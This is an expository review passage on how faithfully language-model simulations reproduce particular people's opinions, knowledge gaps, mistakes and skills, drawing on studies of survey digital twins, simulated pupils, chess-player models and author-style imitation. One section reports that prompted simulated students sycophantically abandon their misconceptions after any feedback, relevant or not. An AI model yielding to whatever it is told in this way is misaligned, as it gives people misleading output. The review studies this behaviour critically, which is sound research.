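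Longer records improve predictions only modestly. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. They also had a model turn each transcript into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of talking. Accuracy was 68.7%, nearly as high as with the full transcripts, so a simulation could presumably predict someone's attitudes well while sounding nothing like them.

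Peng and colleagues found something similar with survey records. A summary of about 13,000 characters did roughly as well as the full 128,000.

### What someone thinks and what would change their mind

So far, the simulations have mostly had to predict answers people already had. Researchers who ask "what if" questions need them to predict how someone would respond to a change. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately.

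The study began with more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. A chatbot interviewed participants about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning (the rules on what people may build where), asking between 8 and 20 questions. Participants then completed a questionnaire about hypothetical changes. For example, they might say how they would feel about cameras if the operators kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem.

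In the first task, the model read part of the interview and inferred a current belief, such as whether the person thinks more reliable technology increases support for cameras. In the second, it predicted the person's opinion after a hypothetical change and how much various reasons would then matter to them. These predictions counted as correct if they were within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

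| Information given | Current belief | Opinion after a change |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| None (most common answer) | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, same person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, person's own interview on the topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best language model on each task, own interview | 77.4% | 68.6% |
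| The people themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

When predicting current beliefs, the best model closed about 61% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. For opinions after a change, it closed 38%. These percentages are rough because the human figures come from only 13 people, but the difference between the tasks is large.

The comparison with demographics makes the interviews seem more useful than they are. Without the person's interview, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at predicting opinions after a change. Adding the interview raised its score by 23 points, but only to five points above a rule that ignores the person.

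Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o somebody else's interview on the same topic. Its accuracy on the second task fell to 39.3%, about the same as with no interview, so the model was evidently using what the particular person had said. But an interview with the same person on another topic helped almost as little. With it, the model scored 58.6% on current beliefs, against 58.5% with demographics alone. If the model had formed a general picture of how someone thinks, reading their views on healthcare should have helped it predict their views on zoning. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic instead of reasoning as the person would. That fits the weak results on Peng and colleagues' new questions.

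The most common mistake in the second task was predicting no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's opinion would change. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. A researcher using such simulations to test a policy would tend to conclude that the policy had no effect.

More interview material didn't solve this problem. Going from five questions and answers to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, but with so few people the gain could be due to chance. Accuracy on opinions after a change never moved by more than a point. The full interview was the single best length for only 2 of the 54 participants in each topic. On healthcare and surveillance, longer interviews made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

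One obvious weakness of the study is that people only reported how they would react to a hypothetical change, and they may be wrong. A model that failed to predict their reports might have been closer to how they would really behave, though the data contain no evidence of this.

### Is a correlation of 0.2 better than it sounds?

The best defence of digital twins comes from Peng and colleagues' own paper, which compared them with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost needs some people's real answers to a question to learn how answers relate to their records before it can predict everyone else's. The twins were given none of these answers, but XGBoost needed about 180 participants' answers to match their correlation. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

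This partly answers the criticism. If a method designed for prediction reaches only 0.29 with the same records, then a correlation of around 0.2 is largely due to the limits of the records or to people being unpredictable, and the language model is doing a fair job with the information it has. Still, 0.29 isn't a true upper limit. XGBoost had hundreds of answers per person to sort through and at most 650 people to learn from, so it might well have done better with more people.

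The figure of 180 is much weaker evidence about whether the twins capture individuals. When Peng and colleagues ran the same comparison using demographics alone, XGBoost needed about 225 participants to catch up, so the demographic persona looked better than the full twin. The results mostly reflect the base model's general knowledge of how different sorts of people answer questions, which is useful but isn't knowledge of a particular person.

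The figure also applies only to ranking people. XGBoost matched the twins' accuracy with about 75 participants. The twins' estimates of the average answer were typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking about ten people. Someone who surveyed 180 people would get a much better estimate of the average as well as the ranking.

A fairer test of the twins' value might be how many interviews they save. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether the personal information in twins is strong and stable enough for this. Standard sampling theory gives a rough estimate for averages. Suppose a researcher surveys some people and adjusts the result using the twins of a much larger group. At best, this reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the twins' answers and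 the people's. A correlation of 0.197 gives a 3.9% reduction, so the researcher could survey 961 people instead of 1,000. With demographics-only personas, whose correlation was 0.145, the researcher would need 979. Collecting 500 answers from every member of the larger group would save 18 more interviews than using demographics alone. For an outcome like the feeling of lacking control, where the correlation was 0.555, the full twins would save about 300.

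## Why simulations know more, or other things, than the person does

A persona changes a model's likely answers without removing anything the model has learned. If a model has learned that the tax relief for working from home has ended, it can still use that fact when it answers as Ruth Calder, the invented tax adviser who missed the change.

To reproduce Calder's mistake, the model has to rate a false statement as more probable than a true one, while still correctly answering the many questions she would get right. Her letters hardly show where her knowledge ends, and the model's later training favours correct answers. A model that knows a subject well can write fluently as someone who half knows it, but it doesn't reliably keep to that person's limits. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox.

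A simulation also lacks much of what the person knows, such as what her father did for a living. When someone asks about that, it has to decline to answer or make something up.

### Digital twins that answer too well

Most of the questions in the study by Peng and colleagues had no right answer. On the few that did, the twins scored higher than the people they represented, often by a wide margin. In one sub-study, 400 people and their twins picked the correct definition of each of six charges, such as a hotel's resort fee or an apartment building's valet trash fee, from four options. Of each group's 2,400 answers, about 1,160 of the people's were wrong, compared with about three of the twins'.

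Two other sub-studies asked how TikTok and Netflix choose what to recommend, and how people deal with incomplete business data.

| | People | Their twins |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct definition of a fee | 51.8% | 99.9% |
| Knew that TikTok uses past behaviour to recommend videos | 90.2% | 99.6% |
| Knew that Netflix does the same | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| Chose to make a rough estimate from partial information | 59.4% | 99.9% |
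| Drew a company's figures together instead of just summarising them | 71.5% | 99.8% |

Nearly every twin scored 100%, even though the instructions asked the twins to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases" and each person's record included answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities. Peng and colleagues suggest that models trained for factual accuracy have difficulty withholding correct information, even when explicitly told to imitate human error. Because the scores are nearly identical, they also don't distinguish someone who recognised one fee from someone who recognised all six.

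Checking the twins' opinions would not have revealed the problem, because their average rating of the fees' fairness nearly matched people's. On a seven-point scale, the twins averaged 3.27 and people averaged 3.28.

Self-descriptions were just as misleading, because the twins reproduced how people describe their reasoning but not how they reason. Participants rated their own habits of thought before the business problems. On the items about quantitative thinking, people averaged 3.58 and twins 3.57, and the correlation between people's ratings and their twins' was about 0.5, which is high for this study. But on an actual problem, all but one of the twins chose to estimate, while about 40% of the people did not.

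Peng and colleagues call this distortion hyper-rationality. The name fits the fee questions well, but some of the twins' behaviour looks more like that of someone who has read psychology textbooks. In a new experiment about green energy plans, people showed the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if you do nothing, but twins didn't. In a well-known experiment about organ donation, twins showed the effect and people didn't. Similarly, prompting people to think about accuracy made no reliable difference to which entertainment headlines they would share, whereas the twins became more discerning, as earlier published work would predict. The most likely explanation is that the model's training text included the famous results. A researcher who validated twins on classic experiments could therefore trust them far too much.

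### Simulated pupils who see their own mistakes

Competence leakage is easiest to catch when someone has written down what the simulated person should not know. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated primary school pupils that teachers use to practise questioning. Each pupil has an assigned profile of knowledge and misconceptions, and a violation is a departure from that profile. Because the pupils are not based on real children, nobody can check their answers against what a particular child would have said.

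One of the pupils, Raphael, always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he makes 325 − 74 come to 351 instead of 251. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the simulation gave the correct answer, 295, but Raphael's method gives 315. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They call it metacognition leakage when the simulation recognises a misconception it should not notice, or learns when its profile specifies that it won't. Offered a hint, the simulated Raphael once explained that it had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, a diagnosis no child with the misconception could have given.

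Human annotators marked 488 violations in 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 transcripts. Knowledge leakage accounted for 36.5% of violations in an addition task, 66.9% in Raphael's subtraction task and 55.4% in a science task about identifying a mystery substance, or about 54% overall. Metacognition leakage accounted for 7.7%, 12.4% and 10.7%, or about 10% overall. Teachers may have asked fewer questions that tested metacognition, so the gap doesn't show that it is easier to simulate.

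These figures also don't measure how often simulated pupils leak, because the sample included only transcripts that contained a violation. Xu and colleagues describe excess competence as the main direction of failure in all three tasks, but this slightly overstates its role in the addition task, where the two kinds of leakage together made up at most 44% of violations. The rest included the opposite error, in which a pupil fails at something it can do according to its profile.

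They then took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science tasks, both run with GPT-5.3-chat, and asked the model the teacher's question again in four ways. The table shows how often its new answer violated the profile.

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the pupil's profile | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, pasted into the model's instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
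| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A fresh conversation in which the model gave its own earlier replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding violations in conversations, because the researchers picked questions that had gone wrong in the middle of one. A question that causes trouble only when asked alone could not have entered the sample. The sample also seems small, since the subtraction percentages are consistent with as few as 20 cases run three times each. But the set-up with no earlier conversation produced the fewest violations in four of the five model configurations tested, including models that had not made the original mistakes. Checking a simulated pupil one question at a time therefore probably makes it look more faithful than it is. Violations may be more common in a long exchange with a teacher because it keeps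 prompting the model to be helpful.

More capable models generally violated the profiles less, but more reasoning didn't consistently help. GPT-5.5 committed slightly fewer violations on isolated questions with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, but more in all three conversational conditions. Extra reasoning could help a model work out what Raphael would say, but it could also help the model work out the correct answer. These results don't settle which effect is stronger in general.

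### What training on real students improves

Assigned profiles don't show how well a simulation matches an actual student. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 2,000 online chats between maths tutors and middle school students. At each point in a conversation, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the student's real one.

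The researchers compared prompted models with smaller ones that they had fine-tuned on other students' chats. One prompted model received a cheat sheet, which summarised the conversation it was simulating, including the student's mistakes. In the table, "same type of message" means that both messages served the same purpose, such as answering a maths question or asking for information. Wording similarity measures how close the messages are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The last column covers only the turns on which the real student made a mistake.

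| Simulated student | Same type of message | Wording similarity | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 0.55 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6% | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 0.74 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and then trained on the study's own measures | 68.4% | 0.74 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1, with the cheat sheet | 51.0% | 0.60 | 18.7% |

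Fine-tuning made the simulated students behave and write much more like real ones, and it improved a measure of how the student's estimated knowledge changed from turn to turn. But it did very little to help them reproduce real students' mistakes. When a real student got something wrong, the best fine-tuned version, a smaller Llama model, made the same mistake only 8.2% of the time. Even the model with the cheat sheet did so less than 20% of the time, so a lack of information about the student's errors can't be the whole problem.

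A cruder measure would have hidden this. The simple prompt (59.3%) slightly beats the fine-tuned models if we check only whether the simulation was right when the student was right and wrong when the student was wrong. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that both the prompted models and the students mostly gave correct answers.

A score of 100% is unrealistic on any of these measures, because a student might well have written something else on another day. The data also contained no earlier chats by the same student, so the simulations had only the conversation so far to learn from. All of them adapted poorly to individuals. Some real students wrote at length and others sounded helpless throughout, but the simulated students varied little.

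*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the kind of individual records that Scarlatos and colleagues lacked. It simulated 60 people: 30 online chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on the pooled records of many learners in each subject to teach it common mistakes. They then trained a separate copy on each person's records and tested it on that person's later ones.

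| How well the simulation matched the person's own responses | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: same move | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| English: similar rate and types of error in essays | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Maths: same choice from four options | 61.2% | 63.8% |

The chess result is the most striking but the least fair comparison. StudentSim's prompt included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program trained to predict what players of a given rating will do, while GPT-5.4's prompt did not. Maia2 alone matched 45.4% of moves, and StudentSim's improvement of about six percentage points over Maia2 is a better guide to what its training added. In maths, the gain over GPT-5.4 was under three points. Still, StudentSim has only 4 billion weights and matched particular people better than the far larger GPT-5.4 in all three subjects, which suggests that individual records are worth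 training on.

The chess and maths scores give credit when the person and the simulation are both right as well as when they make the same error, so matching a person's responses isn't quite the same as reproducing their errors.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the simulations reacted to a tutor. After reading guidance about a mistake, StudentSim gave the corrected answer 91% of the time in chess and 92% in maths, compared with 72% and 71% for GPT-5.4. These figures don't measure whether the real person would have done so. In chess, the corrected answer is a chess engine's best move, and some of the guidance consisted only of leading questions, so a weak player might often have missed it. Yang and colleagues chose the corrected answer as the target because they wanted to train AI tutors, and they acknowledge that only a study with real students could show how a given student would respond.

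### Whether a simulated misconception survives correction

A simulation could do well on that last measure by correcting itself no matter what the tutor said. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) found that prompted models do almost exactly this.

They gave a model a maths problem and a student's wrong answer, told it to play the student, and then supplied one of three kinds of feedback. For a pupil like Raphael, targeted feedback would explain borrowing from the next column. Misaligned feedback would address some other misconception about arithmetic, one that he doesn't have. Generic feedback would tell him only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the simulation switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, then

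selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A student who changes their mind only when the feedback addresses their actual misunderstanding would score 1, while a simulation that corrects itself equally often in all three cases would score 0.

Across seven models, two sets of problems and two styles of prompt, the score never rose above 0.14. On one set, GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, switched to the correct answer after 96% of targeted feedback, 94% of misaligned feedback and 93% of generic feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, switched after 73%, 68% and 59%, respectively. Models that could solve the problems without help tended to be the least selective. They dropped the role and worked out the answer at any hint of an error. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

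The researchers never told the models which misconception lay behind the wrong answer, so the models may not have known which one to maintain. Do and colleagues partly addressed this objection in a further experiment, where they had the models explain the wrong answer before receiving any feedback. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, then abandoned them as soon as they received feedback.

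Fine-tuning raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, by 0.555 on one set of problems and 0.25 on the other, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.447 and 0.09. After training, the simulated students more often defended their wrong answers when the feedback missed the point.

But GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples to fit the researchers' idea of a faithful student. Real students sometimes find a mistake as soon as someone tells them the answer is wrong, and sometimes ignore a good explanation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to keep a misconception until it gets the right feedback, but not how often a real student would.

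### When the records are silent

Suppose Calder once gave a client advice over the phone and no letter mentions it. If the client asks the simulation about the call, no amount of tax knowledge will help it answer. The simulation can say that it doesn't know, which Calder wouldn't say, or it can invent a conversation.

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had little opportunity to decline a question. The software checked that each twin had answered every question in the required format, and ran the model again if anything was missing. A twin could say it didn't know only where the survey offered that as an option.

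One such question asked for the highest level of education the person's father had completed. The twins' records covered the person's own education but not the father's. Almost every twin answered that the father had only finished high school, while the people's answers ranged from less than high school to postgraduate degrees. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.126. The researchers treated the option "Don't know" as missing data, and all 1,163 pairs of answers counted as usable, which implies that no twin chose it.

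"High school" is a reasonable forecast. Its accuracy was 0.733, close to the twins' average across the whole study, so the accuracy score doesn't reveal that the answers were guesses. But because a twin answers in the first person, a reader sees a statement about a particular man's schooling, with no sign that another twin would give the same answer for a different man.

The twins had a similar weakness on questions about work. Their ratings of their own quantitative and intuitive thinking correlated at about 0.5 with the ratings given by the people they simulated. On the same survey's questions about the organisation the person worked for, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.20. Peng and colleagues attributed this to the records, which described the person but contained nothing about the workplace.

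Invented facts also sometimes contradict each other. In the sub-study on recommendations, 51.3% of twins said they never used TikTok, whereas the people they represented most often reported using it for a few hours a month or a few hours a week. But 78.2% of the same group of twins said they gave videos a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to influence what TikTok showed them next, so at least 29% must have claimed both. A charitable reading is that they answered the second question as a hypothetical, though its wording was about what they do when they are on TikTok.

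The twins described experiences they had never had as readily as they stated facts. In a sub-study on emotion, people wrote about feeling grateful or out of control, and their twins did the same. A twin's account was closer in content to its own person's account than chance would predict, so the records did shape what the twin made up. Writing also changed the twins' later ratings of their feelings more than it changed the people's.

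## Whether imitating a person reproduces that person's skill

Letters show little of how an adviser reaches her conclusions, so a simulation built from them could sound skilled without having learned much of her skill. Skill is easier to study in chess, because engines have been stronger than the best humans for about twenty years and can score any move, and websites store thousands of games by individual players. Most of the models in this research are not chatbots, but they learn much as language models do, by predicting what comes next.

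### Predicting a chess player's next move

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from Maia, an earlier version of Maia2 that predicts moves from a player's rating. A rating measures strength from past results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 amateurs on 80% of that person's games, then tested it on games they had held back.

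The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ignored each side's first five moves, because players repeat the same openings. They also tried the method on people who had played fewer games.

| Games by the player | Maia for players of similar rating | Maia fine-tuned on the player |
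|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

A model given only the player's rating matched more than half of the player's moves, and fine-tuning it on 20,000 of the player's games added four percentage points. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 games made the predictions worse. The gains don't come from memorising positions, because the fine-tuned models were still more accurate after fifteen moves by each side, when only 0.02% of positions had appeared in training.

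Playing 5,000 games takes roughly 1,000 hours, so this method is impractical for most people. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can work with only 20 games. The researchers first trained a model on about 1,100 frequent players, giving each player a list of numbers that adjusts the model's predictions. For a newcomer, a second network looks for the most similar of these players. The model starts with a blend of their numbers, then adjusts it to fit the newcomer's games. Accuracy rose from 51.5% for the general model to 53.2% with 20 games, and only to about 53.7% with 500. A fair part of what such a model learns about a person seems to be which other people they resemble.

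Without knowing how often players repeat their own moves in the same position, we can't tell how much room is left above 53%.

### Whether a copy makes the player's own mistakes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether their models could identify a player, including from mistakes alone. They ran all 400 models on 100 games by one person and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. That model was the player's own 98.3% of the time. When they used only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, the figure rose slightly to 98.9%. People evidently blunder in individual ways that the models can predict.

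That is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it sounds. A hundred games contain perhaps 4,000 moves by the player, and over that many moves chance shifts a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. An advantage of four or five points on its own player is therefore more than enough to identify someone, even though the model still gets more than four moves in ten wrong. Openings also make identification much easier. Excluding the first fifteen moves by each side, the models identified the right player only 55% of the time. The blunder test seems to have used whole games, so some of the blunders that helped identify a player may be dubious openings that the player chooses every time.

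More directly, the fine-tuned models predicted moves of every quality, including serious blunders, better than Maia did. But all the models predicted good moves better than bad ones. A copy of a chess player therefore makes that player's mistakes more often than a generic model would, but still fails to reproduce many of them. Tang and colleagues didn't score mistakes separately, so we don't know how many of a player's mistakes a model can reproduce from 20 games.

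### How a copy can outplay the people it learned from

A model that always picks a player's most probable move can match more of the player's moves than one that copies their skill more faithfully. Suppose that in some position a player finds the right move 70% of the time and makes one particular blunder the other 30%. A model that always picks the likelier move will match the player 70% of the time, but it will never blunder. Drawing moves at the player's own odds would reproduce the blunders but match only 58% of the time.

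In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of online chess games, limiting one model to players rated up to 1000, another to 1300 and another to 1500. The training data included moves and results, but not ratings or the rules of chess. With the temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500. By the standard rating formula, a 1500 player scores about 95% against a 1000 player, so the 1000 model would have beaten the players it was trained on nearly every time.

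Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. If k players choose move y in position x with probabilities fᵢ(y|x), a model that imitates them all perfectly learns the average of those probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Moves drawn from this average are, on average, exactly as good as the players' own, so the model can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature changes that. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the players collectively find the best move 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over six different mistakes. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and almost always near zero. This can happen even if no player is that good, as long as their errors differ.

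If 60% of the players make the same mistake, a temperature near zero makes the model repeat it every time. Cancelling errors also helps less when the players make fewer random ones. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because stronger players' moves vary less. They also note that removing errors is different from inventing something no human would have thought of.

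A model that imitates many people can also know more facts than any one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, and 100 imaginary sources who each knew only 20% of the facts and made their own random errors about the rest. A language model fine-tuned on what these sources wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Picking the most common answer doesn't help when people share misconceptions, as real people often do. But a model can still do better than any one source if people write mostly about what they know, as lawyers do about law. It may also combine facts that no single source knew together.

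A simulation's high skill is therefore no evidence that it copies the person faithfully. A simulation of a weak player has failed as a copy if it plays well, and when a simulation of an expert performs like an expert, the skill may have come from thousands of other people whose mistakes cancelled out.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on even a single expert who makes random errors can outperform that expert at a low enough temperature, because it averages the errors out. If Ruth Calder makes a careless slip in one letter out of ten, a model fine-tuned on her letters might drop the slips but repeat any misreading of a rule that she makes consistently.

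### Copies of champions

Very strong players pose the opposite difficulty, because the model has to reach a level that few of its sources have. McIlroy-Young and colleagues made preliminary attempts with grandmasters and didn't get the same gains. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, modelled 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov. They froze Maia2 and trained only a list of numbers for each player. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

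Matching 45% of Kasparov's moves is far from playing like him, because one bad move among the other 55% can lose the game. Move-matching may also be a poor measure of style. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues let the model search ahead, its move-matching accuracy fell to 26.3%, but the overall pattern of its moves came closer to the player's. On their measure, where 0 means identical, the difference fell from 0.141 to 0.101, compared with 0.046 between two sets of the player's own games. They warn that searching ahead may just have smoothed out the pattern, so it's unclear whether the model imitates the player better with or without search.

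In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built copies of eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, from their games against other opponents, then had the copies play each other. The underlying model had learned from players of all levels as well as from professional games, so Hanna used the chess engine Stockfish to discourage poor moves. A move one pawn worse than the best candidate kept only about 14% of its weight. At least some of the copies' strength therefore came from Stockfish.

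Hanna's results indicate that a model can learn Carlsen's openings without learning how often he wins. One method captured the grandmasters' openings fairly well. On a scale from 0 (the copies chose openings exactly as the real players did against each other) to 1 (no overlap), the distance fell from 0.555 with generic models to 0.437. Up to about half of that improvement may be an artefact of having only 25 to 131 real games for each pair. Of the 40,320 ways to match the eight copies with the eight names, the correct one gave the closest fit. Yet this method did not improve predictions of who won. Another method brought the results slightly closer to the real ones but hardly improved the openings.

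### Writing in an author's style

Researchers have to ask readers to judge prose because no engine scores it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Both groups worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in one of the author's real passages.

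For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the events in each one, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages they planned to use in the test.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

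| | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, expert readers | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted models, general readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, expert readers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model, general readers | 80% | 70% |

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For style after fine-tuning, the odds ratios are 8.16 for the experts and 16.65 for general readers. Each one divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, which squares the odds. A 74% preference therefore means odds of about 2.8 to 1 and an odds ratio of about 8. The percentages for the prompted models come from converting the published odds ratios in the same way.

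Asking only general readers would have given a misleading picture of the prompted models. General readers found the models' writing as close to the author's style as the human imitations and somewhat better written, but the experts clearly disagreed with them. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.1 for both style and quality, compared with 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality among the experts. The experts seem to have been put off partly by the clichés, and fine-tuning removed most of that effect.

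Fine-tuning worked about as well for authors with few books as for those with many, plausibly because GPT-4o had already learned a good deal about literary prose and mainly had to stop writing like an assistant. Imitation may be harder for writers who barely appear in the model's training data. Tang and colleagues tried their chess method on 30 obscure authors, starting each imitation from a blend of better-known writers. With 2,000 tokens of an author's text, the blend made the model better at predicting the rest for 22 authors and worse for eight, and most differences were small.

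This is probably the best evidence that imitating a person can reproduce some of that person's skill, because a writer's style is a large part of the skill. But the fine-tuned model beat other imitators, not the authors themselves. It also produced only one test passage for each author, so all the judgments of fine-tuned writing rest on 30 passages. And the original author had already decided what would happen in each passage, so the test measured how well the model could turn an outline into 450 words of good prose, but not whether it could come up with the outline, which a novelist also has to do.

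### When imitation copied only the style

Readers' preferences are even less reliable when the text has to be true. In 2023, many developers thought they could copy ChatGPT's abilities cheaply by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. Researchers could measure both ChatGPT's style and its knowledge, which made it convenient to imitate even though it isn't a person. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

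The models had learned ChatGPT's style. For questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA, one of the base models, also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself gave a list again 83% of the time when asked a second time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, but the models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell.

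| Training on ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Answers to factual questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the models less knowledgeable but made them sound more so, and crowd workers without expertise in the subject didn't notice. GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, showed the same pattern. Training on some 6,000 factual questions and answers worked much better, and closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, which scored 31. Imitation could therefore pass on a narrow ability if the examples exercised it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents knowledge it already has.

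Part of this conclusion changed when developers began training smaller models on a stronger model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, had it write long solutions to a large set of problems, discarded the wrong solutions, and fine-tuned much smaller models on the rest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that one of these smaller models, with 7 billion weights, consistently solved more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts. According to *RLKD* (2025), training on 17,000 selected solutions brought another model close to OpenAI's o1-preview in maths and coding. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites work in which as few as 1,000 solutions produced large gains in maths.

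So imitation no longer copies only style, at least in subjects where a model can learn from worked solutions. But *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion weights or fewer didn't consistently benefit from training on stronger models' reasoning. *RLKD* also cites evidence that a model can learn the form of long reasoning and reach correct answers even when many of its steps are wrong.

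The method doesn't carry over easily to people, because most people's records contain their conclusions but very little of their reasoning. An expert could perhaps write out 1,000 worked cases, and a model trained on them might well become more skilled. But DeepSeek's recipe also discards wrong answers, which would remove the person's characteristic mistakes and make the model a less accurate copy, even though it would give better advice.

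### Simulated professionals

Tests of professional judgement are newer and harder to interpret than tests of chess skill. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, likewise separates how good the work is from whose judgement it represents. Two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same records because they make different assumptions. The survey recommends comparing a professional's AI twin with an assistant that knows only the person's preferences, on cases the person has decided from similar information. A twin that does no better than the assistant has picked up the person's preferences but not their way of weighing evidence.

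*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) tested simulations of chief financial officers on a survey of their expectations. The simulations predicted individual CFOs' answers, and did best when they had the same person's answers to earlier surveys, but they did poorly for CFOs taking the survey for the first time. They seem to reproduce a CFO's attitude more than the CFO's skill, since someone who was optimistic last quarter will often be optimistic this quarter. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model mimics how a CFO thinks.

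Supreme Court justices leave much fuller records of their reasoning. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has models predict how a particular justice will answer the key question in a case, using a profile built only from the justice's earlier opinions. The comparison is an empty persona with no profile. The prompt tells the model not to use the actual outcome, but the outcome of a well-known case may appear many times in the model's training data.

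Some evidence suggests that expert guidance adds something a capable model lacks, though it comes from a group of experts rather than one person. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) built an AI judge to rate how well chatbots' answers were sourced. With the experts' guidance, its ratings of whole answers had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the experts' own, higher than for judges that coding agents built without that guidance. A correlation of 0.37 still leaves a lot of disagreement about which answers are well sourced.

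## What an expert's name or label adds to a model's answers

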